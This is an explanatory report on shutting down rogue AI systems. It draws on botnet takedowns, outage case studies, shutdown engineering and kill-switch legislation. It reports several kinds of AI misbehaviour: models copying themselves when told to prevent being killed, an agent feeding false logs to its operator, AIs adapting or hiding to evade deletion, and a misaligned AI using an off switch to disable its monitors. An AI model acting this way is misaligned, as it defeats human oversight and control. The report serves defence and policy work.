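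The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains how the removal worked. When an infected computer made contact, the server requested its internet address. If the address was in the United States, the FBI and French police sent the command. PlugX then deleted its files and the settings that started it automatically, stopped running and erased itself.

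The operation had several safeguards. The FBI tested the command beforehand and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. The warrants did not allow agents to collect the contents of anyone's computer or change anything else on it. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to return to a judge repeatedly to continue the operation.

The FBI did not tell the owners at first, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change PlugX and keep control of the remaining machines. Afterwards it asked internet providers to notify their customers, and it planned public notices.

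The Justice Department announced that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks by the time the ninth and last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. That is about 9% of the at least 45,000 US addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023, but the share of infected computers that were cleaned is unknown. A home computer's address can change many times a year, a whole office may share one, and some owners had probably cleaned or replaced their machines themselves. In December 2024, the FBI still believed that numerous US computers were infected.

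The removal seems to have caused almost no collateral damage, although the evidence for that is mainly the FBI's own testing. This was partly because the command cleaned only the computer and left any infected flash drive alone. The drive could still infect the next computer somebody plugged it into.

Aimé and Meslay had designed a more thorough method that also cleaned any drive connected at the time. They called it "very intrusive" because it rearranged the folders on the drive and deleted files that PlugX had gathered there. Countries mostly chose the gentler command. The more thorough method would have removed more copies, but it would also have interfered more with people's files, even on machines that were certainly infected.

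Few countries took part in the removal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 asked for records of their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing PlugX and ten did so. Sekoia had taken a week to build a website where countries could choose which networks to clean, and the main obstacles seem to have been legal. A rogue AI would give governments a stronger reason to hurry, but a country that had not settled the legal questions beforehand might still take weeks to agree to a removal.

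### A botnet with no central server

Copies of an AI don't have to connect to a single address, so the better comparison may be Sality, a botnet whose infected computers passed commands directly to one another. According to CyberScoop, Sality infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years and lasted that long because it had no central server.

On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and several governments disrupted the Sality network through sinkholing, which redirects infected machines' communications to computers that the defenders control. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that this cut more than 15,000 machines off from the criminal who ran the network. US authorities and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also acted against web addresses linked to Sality.

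Sinkholing does not remove the malware. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* explains that the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers and emergency response teams to identify infected machines and to help notify their owners and clean the machines. This cleanup can wait because Sality does far less harm without new commands. But an isolated AI might carry on with its plans unaided, so responders would have to remove every copy quickly.

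*Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how CrowdStrike cut off another botnet, Glassworm, in May 2026 by striking all four of its command channels at once. Closing them one at a time could have let the operators send new instructions over the remaining channels. Responders who found 300 copies of an AI would have the same reason to wait until they could act against all of them together, though the AI could do more harm in the meantime.

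Letting owners undo a change helps when responders act on uncertain evidence. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had sent commands to home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The commands restored safe settings and blocked the hackers' way back in. Owners could reverse the changes by pressing the router's reset button. Deleting a copy of an AI is harder to undo, so responders might first suspend the program and delete it only after checking that it is the right one.

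### Welchia

An earlier attempt to remove malicious software went badly. In August 2003, the Blaster worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, was spreading among Windows computers. About a week later, an unknown person released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw and restarted the computer. Its author had also programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

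Welchia did much of its damage while looking for computers to infect. Each copy sent test messages to many addresses to see which answered, and together these messages clogged networks. In September it got into the US State Department, where the system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours. Welchia also infected computers that had never had Blaster, since it needed only the flaw that Blaster had also used.

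The FBI avoided these problems with PlugX because its command could not spread and went only to machines that had already made contact. Welchia had no list of targets, so it had to spread to find them. Responders who released a self-spreading tool against an AI they could not locate would take a similar risk, even if they tested the tool much more carefully than Welchia's author did.

### Why an AI is not like ordinary malware

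An AI is much larger than a typical botnet program, which may be no bigger than a photo file. One terabyte of weights would not fit on many home computers, and running a model that size takes expensive chips. An eight-chip AI server uses roughly as much electricity as seven average American homes, so a household would notice the heat, the noise and the power bill. The Justice Department (2026) reported that four botnets included more than three million devices as of March 2026, but most household gadgets could not run a large model.

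Size offers less protection against smaller models. A model with nine billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) takes up about 4.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits. At 100 megabits per second, it would download in six minutes, which wouldn't look suspicious in a house where people stream films.

Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with cheap Android TV boxes and several models, some with only eight or nine billion parameters. The results suggest small models may soon be able to find suitable devices, set them up for inference and spread work among them. Anthropic did not show a fully autonomous AI worm operating outside the laboratory. Small models are less capable than the large ones that worry officials most, but many weak copies could still do harm or help a stronger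 one hide.

An AI may also adapt, whereas PlugX kept contacting an abandoned address for years. An AI that noticed its copies disappearing might change how they communicate, move them to other machines or disguise them as legitimate software. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype that learns as it spreads. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports tests at Fudan University in Shanghai in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

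These experiments show that some models can copy themselves and that a worm can learn, but they don't show that an AI could evade a determined search for months. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reports that experts disagree about how worried to be. Still, responders should not expect a rogue AI to have a delete command that anyone who takes over its server can use.

### RAND's two AI tools

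Vermeer also considers two hypothetical AI tools for use against a rogue AI that has already spread. "Digital vermin", an idea from the RAND researcher Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power so that the rogue AI had less. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Vermeer calls these tools more targeted than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown because they would act on software and leave power stations and communications intact. Vermeer also considers them more likely to work, though still highly speculative. The paper suggests using them before an internet shutdown, which makes sense because they could not easily reach infected machines once the connections were down.

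The description fits the hunter much better than the vermin. Vermin would take processing power from everything else on a computer, and they might spread to machines that the rogue AI had never reached. A hospital's server could become very slow even if it held no copy of the AI. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch so that people could remove the vermin afterwards, but considers it optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without one, the vermin could keep running after the emergency was over.

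The hunter has to be both strong and obedient, which Vermeer thinks may be "mutually exclusive". It might lose if it had to ask permission before each action and the rogue AI did not. Letting it choose its own targets and methods might allow it to win, but would also give it much of the independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. Other AI systems could supervise it, though their restrictions might also make it too weak.

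The hunter's operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided that more computing power does make an AI more capable.

Those data centres could also make the hunter easier to control. If its model ran only there and sent small, limited programs to the infected machines, its operators could stop it by refusing its requests for inference, just as a provider can stop any other agent. However, the hunter would then depend on a connection that the rogue AI might block.

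Even a hunter program that followed its instructions could delete the wrong copies. If the rogue AI used an open-weight model, thousands of people might be running identical files for legitimate reasons. Hugging Face used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack. If the attackers had also been running GLM-5.2, a hunter that identified its targets by their weights could have deleted Hugging Face's copy. To tell the copies apart, the hunter would need evidence of what each one was doing, which is harder to collect than a file's name or size.

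A hunter that crossed borders without permission might also look like a cyberattack. Only ten countries took part in removing PlugX, even though the tool was a single tested command that could not spread. Governments would probably be much slower to let in a foreign AI that could break into computers and delete software.

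## Engineering requirements for an effective and narrow shutdown

Whether responders suspend an account, unplug a rack or delete a hidden copy, they need much the same preparation. They have to find the dangerous system, stop it without stopping its neighbours and make sure it stays stopped. These are the requirements, in the order responders would use them:

1. Identify the system. Responders need something that separates it from everything that resembles it, such as a model version, an account or a job number. Otherwise they may stop the wrong thing. In July 2025, staff replacing hardware at a Google data centre disconnected a network switch that was in use instead of the intended one. The region had errors for up to 1 hour 57 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), and this was planned work with nobody trying to mislead the staff.
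2. Know where it runs. Cloud software often moves work between machines, so a list of locations soon goes out of date. Any copy missing from the list survives, as OpenAI's overlooked model version did in July 2026.
3. Know what depends on it. Without this, nobody knows whom to warn or help first. The Californian electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) updates its list of critical facilities every month before it has to cut anyone's power. PG&E's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2026) concedes that the list may still have gaps, because the company knows only what customers and public agencies tell it.
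4. Isolate it. This takes a control that acts on the system alone, such as a block on one account or a switch for one rack. Without one, responders may know exactly which rack holds the agent and still have to shut down the building.
5. Act before it spreads. Somebody with authority has to be available at any hour, and the control has to work at once. Google had prepared a "red button" for turning off a new check on requests to its cloud. When that check started crashing worldwide in June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes but needed about 25 to get the button ready and 40 to finish applying it, according to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).
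6. Keep evidence. Without a server's memory and logs, responders may never learn whether the alarm was false. Saving two terabytes of memory over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, which is too long to leave a dangerous agent online, so they should isolate the server first.
7. Bring in the fallback. It needs spare capacity as well as the right abilities. On 20 October 2026, one of Google's London data centres lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reports that its work failed over to other machines, and multiple services had problems across the London region for about six hours.
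8. Confirm the stop. Responders need evidence from outside the system, because a quiet monitor may simply have stopped working. Google's June 2025 outage also disabled the service it uses to announce outages, and some customers lost their own monitoring.
9. Restore the rest. If everything restarts at once, the restart can cause a second failure. In the June outage, so many programs restarted together in one of Google's larger regions that they overloaded a shared database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

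### A worked example of coverage and selectivity

Suppose a cloud region has 20,000 chips, and 400 of them are each running one copy of a dangerous model. Responders can cut power to the whole region or suspend the accounts they have linked to the model. Those accounts control 380 of the 400 chips running the model, along with 20 chips used for harmless work.

| | Chips stopped | Dangerous copies stopped | Coverage | Selectivity |
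|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the region | 20,000 | 400 | 400 ÷ 400 = 100% | 400 ÷ 20,000 = 2% |
| Suspend the accounts | 400 | 380 | 380 ÷ 400 = 95% | 380 ÷ 400 = 95% |

The regional cut stops 19,600 more chips than the suspension, but only 20 of those, about one in a thousand, are dangerous. If the copies cannot spread and each does about the same amount of harm, stopping the last 5% will rarely justify that much disruption.

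If the 20 surviving copies can replicate, they need about 4.3 doublings to return to the original 400. Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a fast connection, so if free chips were easy to find, the model could be back to 400 copies in just under an hour. If it had to break into every new machine and doubled only once a day, responders would have more than four days to find the surviving copies.

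In general, the number of doublings is log₂(1 ÷ (1 − coverage)):

| Coverage | Survivors out of 400 | Doublings needed to reach 400 again |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 1 |
| 90% | 40 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 4 | 6.6 |
| 99.75% | 1 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 0 | The model cannot return |

Stopping all but one copy, rather than 95% of them, delays regrowth by only about four more doublings. Stopping the last copy ends the problem, provided nobody has a stored copy of the weights to restart from.

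Responders can also repeat the narrow shutdown. If each sweep stops 95% of the copies and sweeps are two doublings apart, the number of copies falls from 400 to 20, grows to 80, falls to 4, grows to 16 and falls to about one. If the sweeps are five doublings apart, the 20 survivors grow to 640 before the next sweep leaves 32, and more copies survive each sweep than the one before. The break-even interval is the same 4.3 doublings. These figures are optimistic, because the copies that survive the first sweep are probably the hardest to find.

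Slowing the spread of copies helps as much as sweeping for them more often. The provider could stop renting out additional chips in the region for a few hours. Customers would keep the chips they had, though some might run short of capacity at busy times, and the surviving copies would have far fewer chips to spread to.

Coverage has to take priority over selectivity when surviving copies can multiply faster than responders can find them, or when a single copy can do most of the harm, for instance because it holds a key that gives it access to thousands of companies' systems.

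Even then, the broad shutdown has to reach the surviving copies to justify its damage. Suppose 20 more copies are running in another region. The regional power cut now stops 400 of 420 copies, or about 95%. Account suspensions apply in every region, so they might stop 19 of the extra 20, bringing their total to 399 of 420, also about 95%. The power cut would then shut down 19,600 chips that aren't running the model while stopping about the same share of copies.

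### How refineries and chemical plants do it

Refineries and chemical plants have needed emergency shutdowns for decades, because stopping too late can cause an explosion and stopping needlessly is expensive. Feldgoise and colleagues cite these plants' "safety instrumented systems" as a widely used, standardised form of kill switch.

In an industrial plant's shutdown system, sensors measure something like the pressure in a tank, and a controller, usually separate from the one that runs the plant, compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the reading is too high, the controller closes valves or stops pumps. Many of the valves need electricity or compressed air to stay open, and a spring shuts them when the supply fails, so a broken control line stops the flow. OpenAI's Control Room follows the same principle when it refuses requests during a failure. Large plants also have several levels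 of shutdown, from one piece of equipment to the entire site.

Unlike engineers monitoring a pressure tank, people responding to an AI incident don't know the system's safe limits, and the system may be trying to deceive their monitors. They can still borrow a method that industrial plants use to cope with faulty sensors, which is to install several and act when enough of them agree.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of dangerous events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks it makes when nothing is wrong. If either of two detectors can trigger a shutdown, both have to fail for a danger to go unnoticed, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But there are now two sources of false alarms. Requiring both detectors to agree reverses the figures. With three detectors and a majority vote, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

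3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

| What triggers the shutdown | Dangers missed | False alarms per check | False alarms in a year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single detector | 1% | 1% | 88 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | About 2% | 174 |
| Both of two | About 2% | 0.01% | About 1 |
| Any two of three | About 0.03% | About 0.03% | About 3 |

Barnett and Scher list the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers as an open research question. The balance probably depends on how much damage the shutdown does. Letting either of two detectors pause a single session might be sensible, since a mistaken pause does little harm, but 174 mistaken regional blackouts a year would be intolerable. The same detectors could trigger both kinds of shutdown under different voting rules.

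All these figures hold only if the detectors fail independently, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Real equipment often has a shared weakness. Suppose one in ten of the misses comes from a cause that affects every detector, such as a gap in the data they all use. That alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of missing a danger. Two-of-three voting would then miss four times as many dangers as before, or about 0.12%, and the either-of-two rule would miss about eleven times as many as before.

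An adversary makes it much less safe to assume that detectors fail independently, because it can look for actions that every detector overlooks. The agent in the Brown University illustration fed its operator false logs, and three monitors reading those logs would all have missed the attack. Similarly, the same input might deceive all three copies of a monitoring model. An adversary could also cause false alarms on purpose, either to shut down an innocent system or to teach staff to ignore the alarm.

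Detectors that rely on different evidence are harder to fool all at once. One might examine the agent's requests at the provider, another the traffic leaving the building, and a third the reports from organisations under attack. An agent that could falsify a server's logs might have no access to someone else's network meter. However, multiplying the detectors' individual error rates does not give the chance of fooling all three.

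### How California narrowed its wildfire power cuts

Strong winds can push branches onto power lines and start fires in dry country, so California's electricity companies switch lines off in advance when the forecast is bad enough. They call this a public safety power shutoff. These shutoffs used to be broad, but the companies have narrowed them and published some of the results.

In the week of 7 October 2019, power shutoffs by the California utility PG&E affected up to 700,000 accounts serving about 2 million people. The state's utility regulator, the CPUC (2019), held an emergency meeting about the shutoffs and called their scale unprecedented. Christen Smith reported for the trade publication RTO Insider that PG&E's shutoffs throughout October left nearly 2.4 million residents without power.

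PG&E's blackouts were imprecise partly because of the layout of its network. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E’s blackouts were ‘not surgical by any stretch’* (2019) explains that the company relied on single lines that often ran very long distances. Switching off a dangerous stretch of such a line can also cut off everyone beyond it.

Over six years, starting in 2013, San Diego Gas & Electric ordered 13 shutoffs. They cut off 52,000 customers in total, and a couple affected only one or two customers. The company never switched off the large transmission lines that supply whole regions, and around 2017 it began using "sectionalizing" devices, which divide a line into parts that it can switch off separately. PG&E serves roughly four times as many customers, but its October shutoffs affected 13 times as many accounts in one week as San Diego's had in those six years.

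PG&E has since added similar switches and improved its forecasts. It now divides the affected network into "Time-Places" (PG&E, 2025). Each is a connected part of the grid where the company expects dangerous weather at about the same time, so it can switch the area off as a unit. A shutoff in August 2021 affected about 50,000 customers, according to PG&E's *PSPS Update* (2021). The six shutoffs the company ordered in 2024 were smaller in scope than those of 2019 and 2020, according to its *2026–2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan*.

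Some of the improvement may be due to favorable weather, and the published figures do not separate the effect of the switches from that of better forecasts. But the case is good evidence that a company can make a broad shutdown much narrower by dividing its network and locating the danger more precisely.

It is harder to measure whether the shutoffs work, because nobody can count fires that never started. PG&E estimates that they reduce the risk of catastrophic wildfire by 95%. The company has an interest in reporting a high figure, but it also reports finding 1,439 cases of damage or hazards in 27 shutoffs between 2019 and 2024, an average of 53 per shutoff. Not all of them would have started a fire if the power had been on, but a single fire could have been catastrophic.

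A later shutoff in October 2019 shows how a narrow cut can miss the source of danger. PG&E (2019) reports cutting power to about 177,000 customers between 23 and 25 October, in four phases across four areas. The Kincade Fire began at 9:27 pm on the first day and burned 77,758 acres. By the end of 2025, PG&E had paid out $1.287 billion over it. State investigators traced the fire to a high-voltage PG&E line that the company had left on when it switched off smaller lines nearby. Finer switches would not have prevented the fire, because PG&E left the line on after forecast winds did not meet its criteria for switching off high-voltage lines.

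Even with better switches, companies could still break the rules for using them. The CPUC (2021) found that PG&E, San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison had all broken its guidelines in many of their 2019 power shutoffs.

Data centres could follow PG&E's example when restoring service after a shutdown. The utility's crews inspect power lines before switching them back on. In August 2021 they checked 3,200 miles of line and found at least four cases of damage or hazards that could have started fires. In 2024, PG&E briefly restored power to some customers between two spells of dangerous weather so they could cool their homes and charge their devices. A data centre might similarly restore service to uninvolved tenants for an hour so they could move urgent work, provided it kept the suspect machines switched off.

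Wildfire crews usually get more warning than AI responders would. PG&E (2026) describes a May 2026 shutoff that began four days after forecasters first noticed the weather. An escaped agent is more like a branch that falls without warning. For that kind of threat, PG&E has separate automatic safety settings that cut power within a tenth of a second of detecting it, according to its *Wildfire Mitigation Plan & Related Documents*. Customers keep their electricity until a threat is detected, but they get no notice before losing it.

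### Keeping the shutdown controls out of the wrong hands

A control that can stop any AI within seconds would be worth stealing. Barnett and Scher warn that hackers, unauthorized people or a misaligned AI might get hold of an off switch, and that the AI might use it against other AI systems. Such an AI could first shut down the monitors watching it, then the models defenders were using to investigate.

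Shutdown controls need a strong login and should run on computers that the AI cannot reach. But a strong login may also lock out staff. Cloudflare had two large outages in late 2025, one in November that disrupted ChatGPT and another on 5 December. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's security systems slowed the response both times by keeping staff from the tools they needed. In November, customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had also failed.

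Cloudflare has since built backup ways for authorized staff to access 18 key services. Only a handful of people could use the previous emergency routes. The change should make the next repair quicker, but an intruder now has more routes and more employees to target.

Requiring several people to approve a shutdown protects against one stolen key, but it can cause delay. Suppose five people hold keys. Responders have an 80% chance of reaching each person within ten minutes, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key.

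| Keys required | Chance of assembling them within ten minutes | Chance that a thief gets enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | Almost none |

Two of five looks like a good compromise. These figures, like the detector figures, assume independence, but a phone network failure or a flaw in the device that stores the keys could affect all five people at once.

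The number of people who must approve a shutdown could depend on how much damage it would cause. One person on duty might be able to suspend an account, while withdrawing a model would take two people and shutting down a region three. Restarting a suspect system should probably take more people than stopping it did, so that an agent could not undo a shutdown by deceiving one employee.

The controls can also fail when responders need them. Barnett and Scher ask whether a data centre has several independent ways to shut down. If each of two methods works 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, at least one will work 99% of the time. Two buttons that send commands through the same server would not give that protection, because a server failure could disable both.

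### The CrowdStrike failure and staged action

A shutdown command that contains a mistake can do great damage if it reaches every machine at once, even when no intruder is involved. The security company CrowdStrike caused this kind of damage in July 2024 with a faulty update meant to protect computers.

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the software small files that help it recognise new attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a faulty file, and computers that loaded it crashed, restarted and crashed again. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's count. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*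 lists hospitals and airlines among the organisations affected.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new file that required the software to check 21 pieces of information, when the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

The mismatch had existed since February. Several earlier files had worked properly on customers' computers because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never read it. CrowdStrike's tests also accepted any value for that item, so they could not reveal the problem. An automatic checker examined the new file, but it was built on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 items.

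CrowdStrike had several layers of protection, but they could all miss the same error, as can detectors that all read the same log. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in just over an hour, but it took about ten days for 99% of the usual number of computers to reconnect.

CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines and checking for problems before moving on to larger groups. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

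Kill switches can fail in the same way, as Cloudflare discovered in its December 2025 outage. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were rolling out protection against a newly discovered security flaw when an internal testing tool interfered. Following the standard procedure, they turned the tool off with a kill switch that they had used safely before. But nobody had used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The change reached the whole network within seconds. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors, and the company took about 25 minutes to fix the problem.

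*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) strongly supports kill switches despite the outage, because every system eventually behaves in unexpected ways and operators then need as many ways to change it as possible. That is a good reason to build them, but the outage suggests that operators should test a kill switch on everything it might have to stop, since a switch that works on one kind of target may fail on another.

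Cloudflare now releases most changes of this sort gradually and reverses them automatically if errors appear. Some of its systems update free customers first and the most important customers last. The equivalent for an AI shutdown would be to stop a few suspect machines, check that the neighbouring machines still work, and then stop the other suspect machines.

Shutting down in stages takes longer and may warn the AI. If responders stopped 1% of the machines, then 10%, then all of them, with five-minute checks in between, they would finish ten minutes later than if they stopped every machine at once. A model that doubled every 13 minutes could grow by about two-thirds in that time.

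Responders can avoid most of the delay of a staged shutdown by testing the stop command beforehand. They could send it to harmless jobs on every type of machine, fix whatever went wrong, and then use the proven command everywhere at once in an emergency. They might still stage the broadest measures, such as closing several data centres, where a mistake would do more damage than a ten-minute delay.

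### What drills can show

Engineers at chemical plants can test an emergency valve without stopping production by closing it partway, checking that it moves, and reopening it. This shows that the valve is not stuck, but not that it would seal completely. An AI operator could run an equivalent test by starting a harmless job every day and using the real shutdown controls to stop it.

Larger drills also test the staff. Cloudflare practised with small teams before more than 200 people took part in a company-wide exercise on 7 April 2026. PG&E ran a tabletop exercise and a full-scale one that spring, in which staff and outside agencies responded to simulated extreme weather. Even so, bad weather led the company to order its first May shutoffs before some of its plans for the 2026 season were ready.

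An AI provider could hide harmless copies of a model on its own network and ask responders to find and stop them. The drill would measure coverage, selectivity and the time each step took. A perfect score could still overstate the responders' reliability. Responders with a 6% chance of missing each copy would find all 50 hidden copies in about one drill out of 22. To show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 1% of copies, responders would have to find about 300 in a row.

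Hidden test copies in a drill also stay where the organisers put them, while a real agent might move, forge its logs or behave normally until the search was over. Organisers can make the drill harder by having a team of experts, or another AI, try to evade the responders, but they cannot know whether a future system would use the same tricks. An agent that had read the report on the drill would know what the responders looked for.

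Officials may also behave differently in a real emergency than in a drill. They might approve a blackout in five minutes during an exercise but take hours when real patients depend on the power. Although a drill can reveal that nobody has the right phone number, officials taking part in it don't feel the fear of wrongly shutting down a hospital's computer system.

Some dependencies will become apparent only when the service stops. Operators can look for these by switching off one small part at a time, with the customers' agreement. They cannot responsibly shut down a whole region as a test, so the broadest shutdowns will always be the least tested. Narrow tools can be tested in routine use, because providers already suspend accounts for fraud and other abuse. Each suspension lets them check whether the controls work, how many innocent users are affected and how quickly staff can correct a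 mistake.

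## How bills and government proposals treat the damage a shutdown can do

California's legislators considered the damage from an AI shutdown almost two years before a company had to switch off a new model quickly. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. A full shutdown meant halting the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control.

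A developer shutting down a model would also have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. This duty was weak because the developer could still go ahead with the shutdown. The developer might also not know about the disruption, since a hospital may use a product that another company built on the model. The bill required an all-or-nothing shutdown, with no milder measures such as slowing the service, and state officials could not have ordered one without going to court.

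Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Fiona Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face among the companies that called it a threat to innovation and complained of "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. The setting also matters for collateral damage, because shutting down a model that helps run a hospital does far more harm than shutting down one that writes advertisements.

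California then dropped the idea for two years. Jackson notes that a June 2025 expert report on regulating AI did not mention a kill switch. The bill that succeeded SB 1047 focused on transparency. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its main duties include reporting incidents within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers.

### What companies would have to be able to stop

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to make rules requiring the companies it covers to be able to:

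- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

The third item would require providers to have a selective tool. Most large providers can already suspend accounts, but a legal duty would give them a reason to maintain that ability and extend it to patterns of use that span many accounts. The duty would not solve every identification problem. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could presumably block any user it chose but could not tell which users were foreign.

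The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. A developer might take it to mean switching off its own servers, while the department might think it also covers copies that other firms run under licence, which the developer may be unable to stop.

The department would also have to consider requiring a wider set of graded measures, for use when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that recalls the paper by O'Brien and colleagues. It includes:

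- slowing inference, or limiting users' access or the computing power available to the system
- disabling or restricting a capability
- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

These measures should match the severity and immediacy of the risk. However, the department only has to consider them and could decide against them, leaving companies with the first list and no duty to prepare for throttling or fallback. The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), makes the bill sound stronger. According to the announcement, companies would have to maintain the ability to throttle their systems, and the act would establish the graded framework.

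The backup provision matters most to people who depend on the AI, and a developer could not fulfil it alone. For example, a developer can keep an older model ready for a hospital, but only the hospital knows whether that model is good enough to read its scans. Rules would protect patients much better if they required developers to identify their important customers and test fallbacks with them, rather than only to keep an older model.

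### The infrastructure clause and emergency orders

When it writes its rules, the department must consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure". The separate part of the bill on emergency orders does not repeat this clause. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

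The word "proportionate" offers some protection, but the bill ties it to the incident, not to the side effects of the response. In the decision rule given earlier, the nature of an incident helps the Secretary estimate the harm at stake, H, and its immediacy indicates how soon that harm may come, but neither is related to the collateral damage, C.

Suppose a model serves 10,000 business customers, including 40 hospitals, and one customer's agent starts breaking into banks. The Secretary could order the company to suspend that account or to stop inference for everyone. Either order might be proportionate to an attack on banks, and the emergency provisions don't require the Secretary to ask about the hospitals.

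The omission may matter less in practice. If the department wrote its rules with hospitals in mind and required fallbacks, any later order would do less damage. A sensible Secretary would ask about hospitals anyway, and a judge might decide that a measure is disproportionate if it does more harm than it prevents. But the Secretary may be acting at night on incomplete evidence, and an explicit duty would make someone more likely to ask.

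Such a duty could cause delay, since working out who depends on a popular model could take days. The 2010 bill on cyber emergencies had a more practical test, the "least disruptive means feasible". Officials would only have to compare the available tools and choose the least disruptive one that works. In the example, they could see at once that suspending one account disrupts less than stopping 10,000, but they would still have to decide whether the narrower measure was enough.

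The 2010 bill also limited an emergency to 30 days at a time. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on an order and no procedure for restoring the service, although a shutdown usually does more damage the longer it lasts.

### Notice, checks and appeals

After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model weights and monitoring records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, monitoring data, an inspection or a forensic review. This independent check is one of the bill's better features, because a company could honestly report success while a version it had overlooked was still running, as happened at OpenAI in July.

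The notice has to explain how the order might affect each user. But the company would send it only after the order was issued, and the bill sets no minimum warning period. An urgent order may leave no time for warning, so customers would still need fallbacks that start immediately. A notice to every user could also reach the agent, as with notices to the tenants of a data centre. The company might be allowed to leave out the agent's account, because it only has to give notice "to the extent practicable".

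A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. The order remains in force throughout, so a mistaken shutdown could last seven days before the company gets an answer if it files at the last moment. If the shutdown cost customers $100 million a day, the total would be $700 million. The company can also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order.

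Only the company under the order has these rights. A hospital that lost its AI service could not use the bill's appeal process, even if it suffered more than the developer. It would have to persuade the developer to appeal or find some other basis for a lawsuit.

The Secretary must report each order to Congress, naming the company, the actions ordered and the finding behind them, but doesn't have to estimate the collateral damage. Adding an estimate would take little work, and after a few orders officials would have real figures to compare with the invented ones they must otherwise use. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws don't apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so outsiders might find it hard to work out the damage themselves.

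### Penalties and the size of a shutdown

A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In both cases the department would first have to give notice and hold a hearing.

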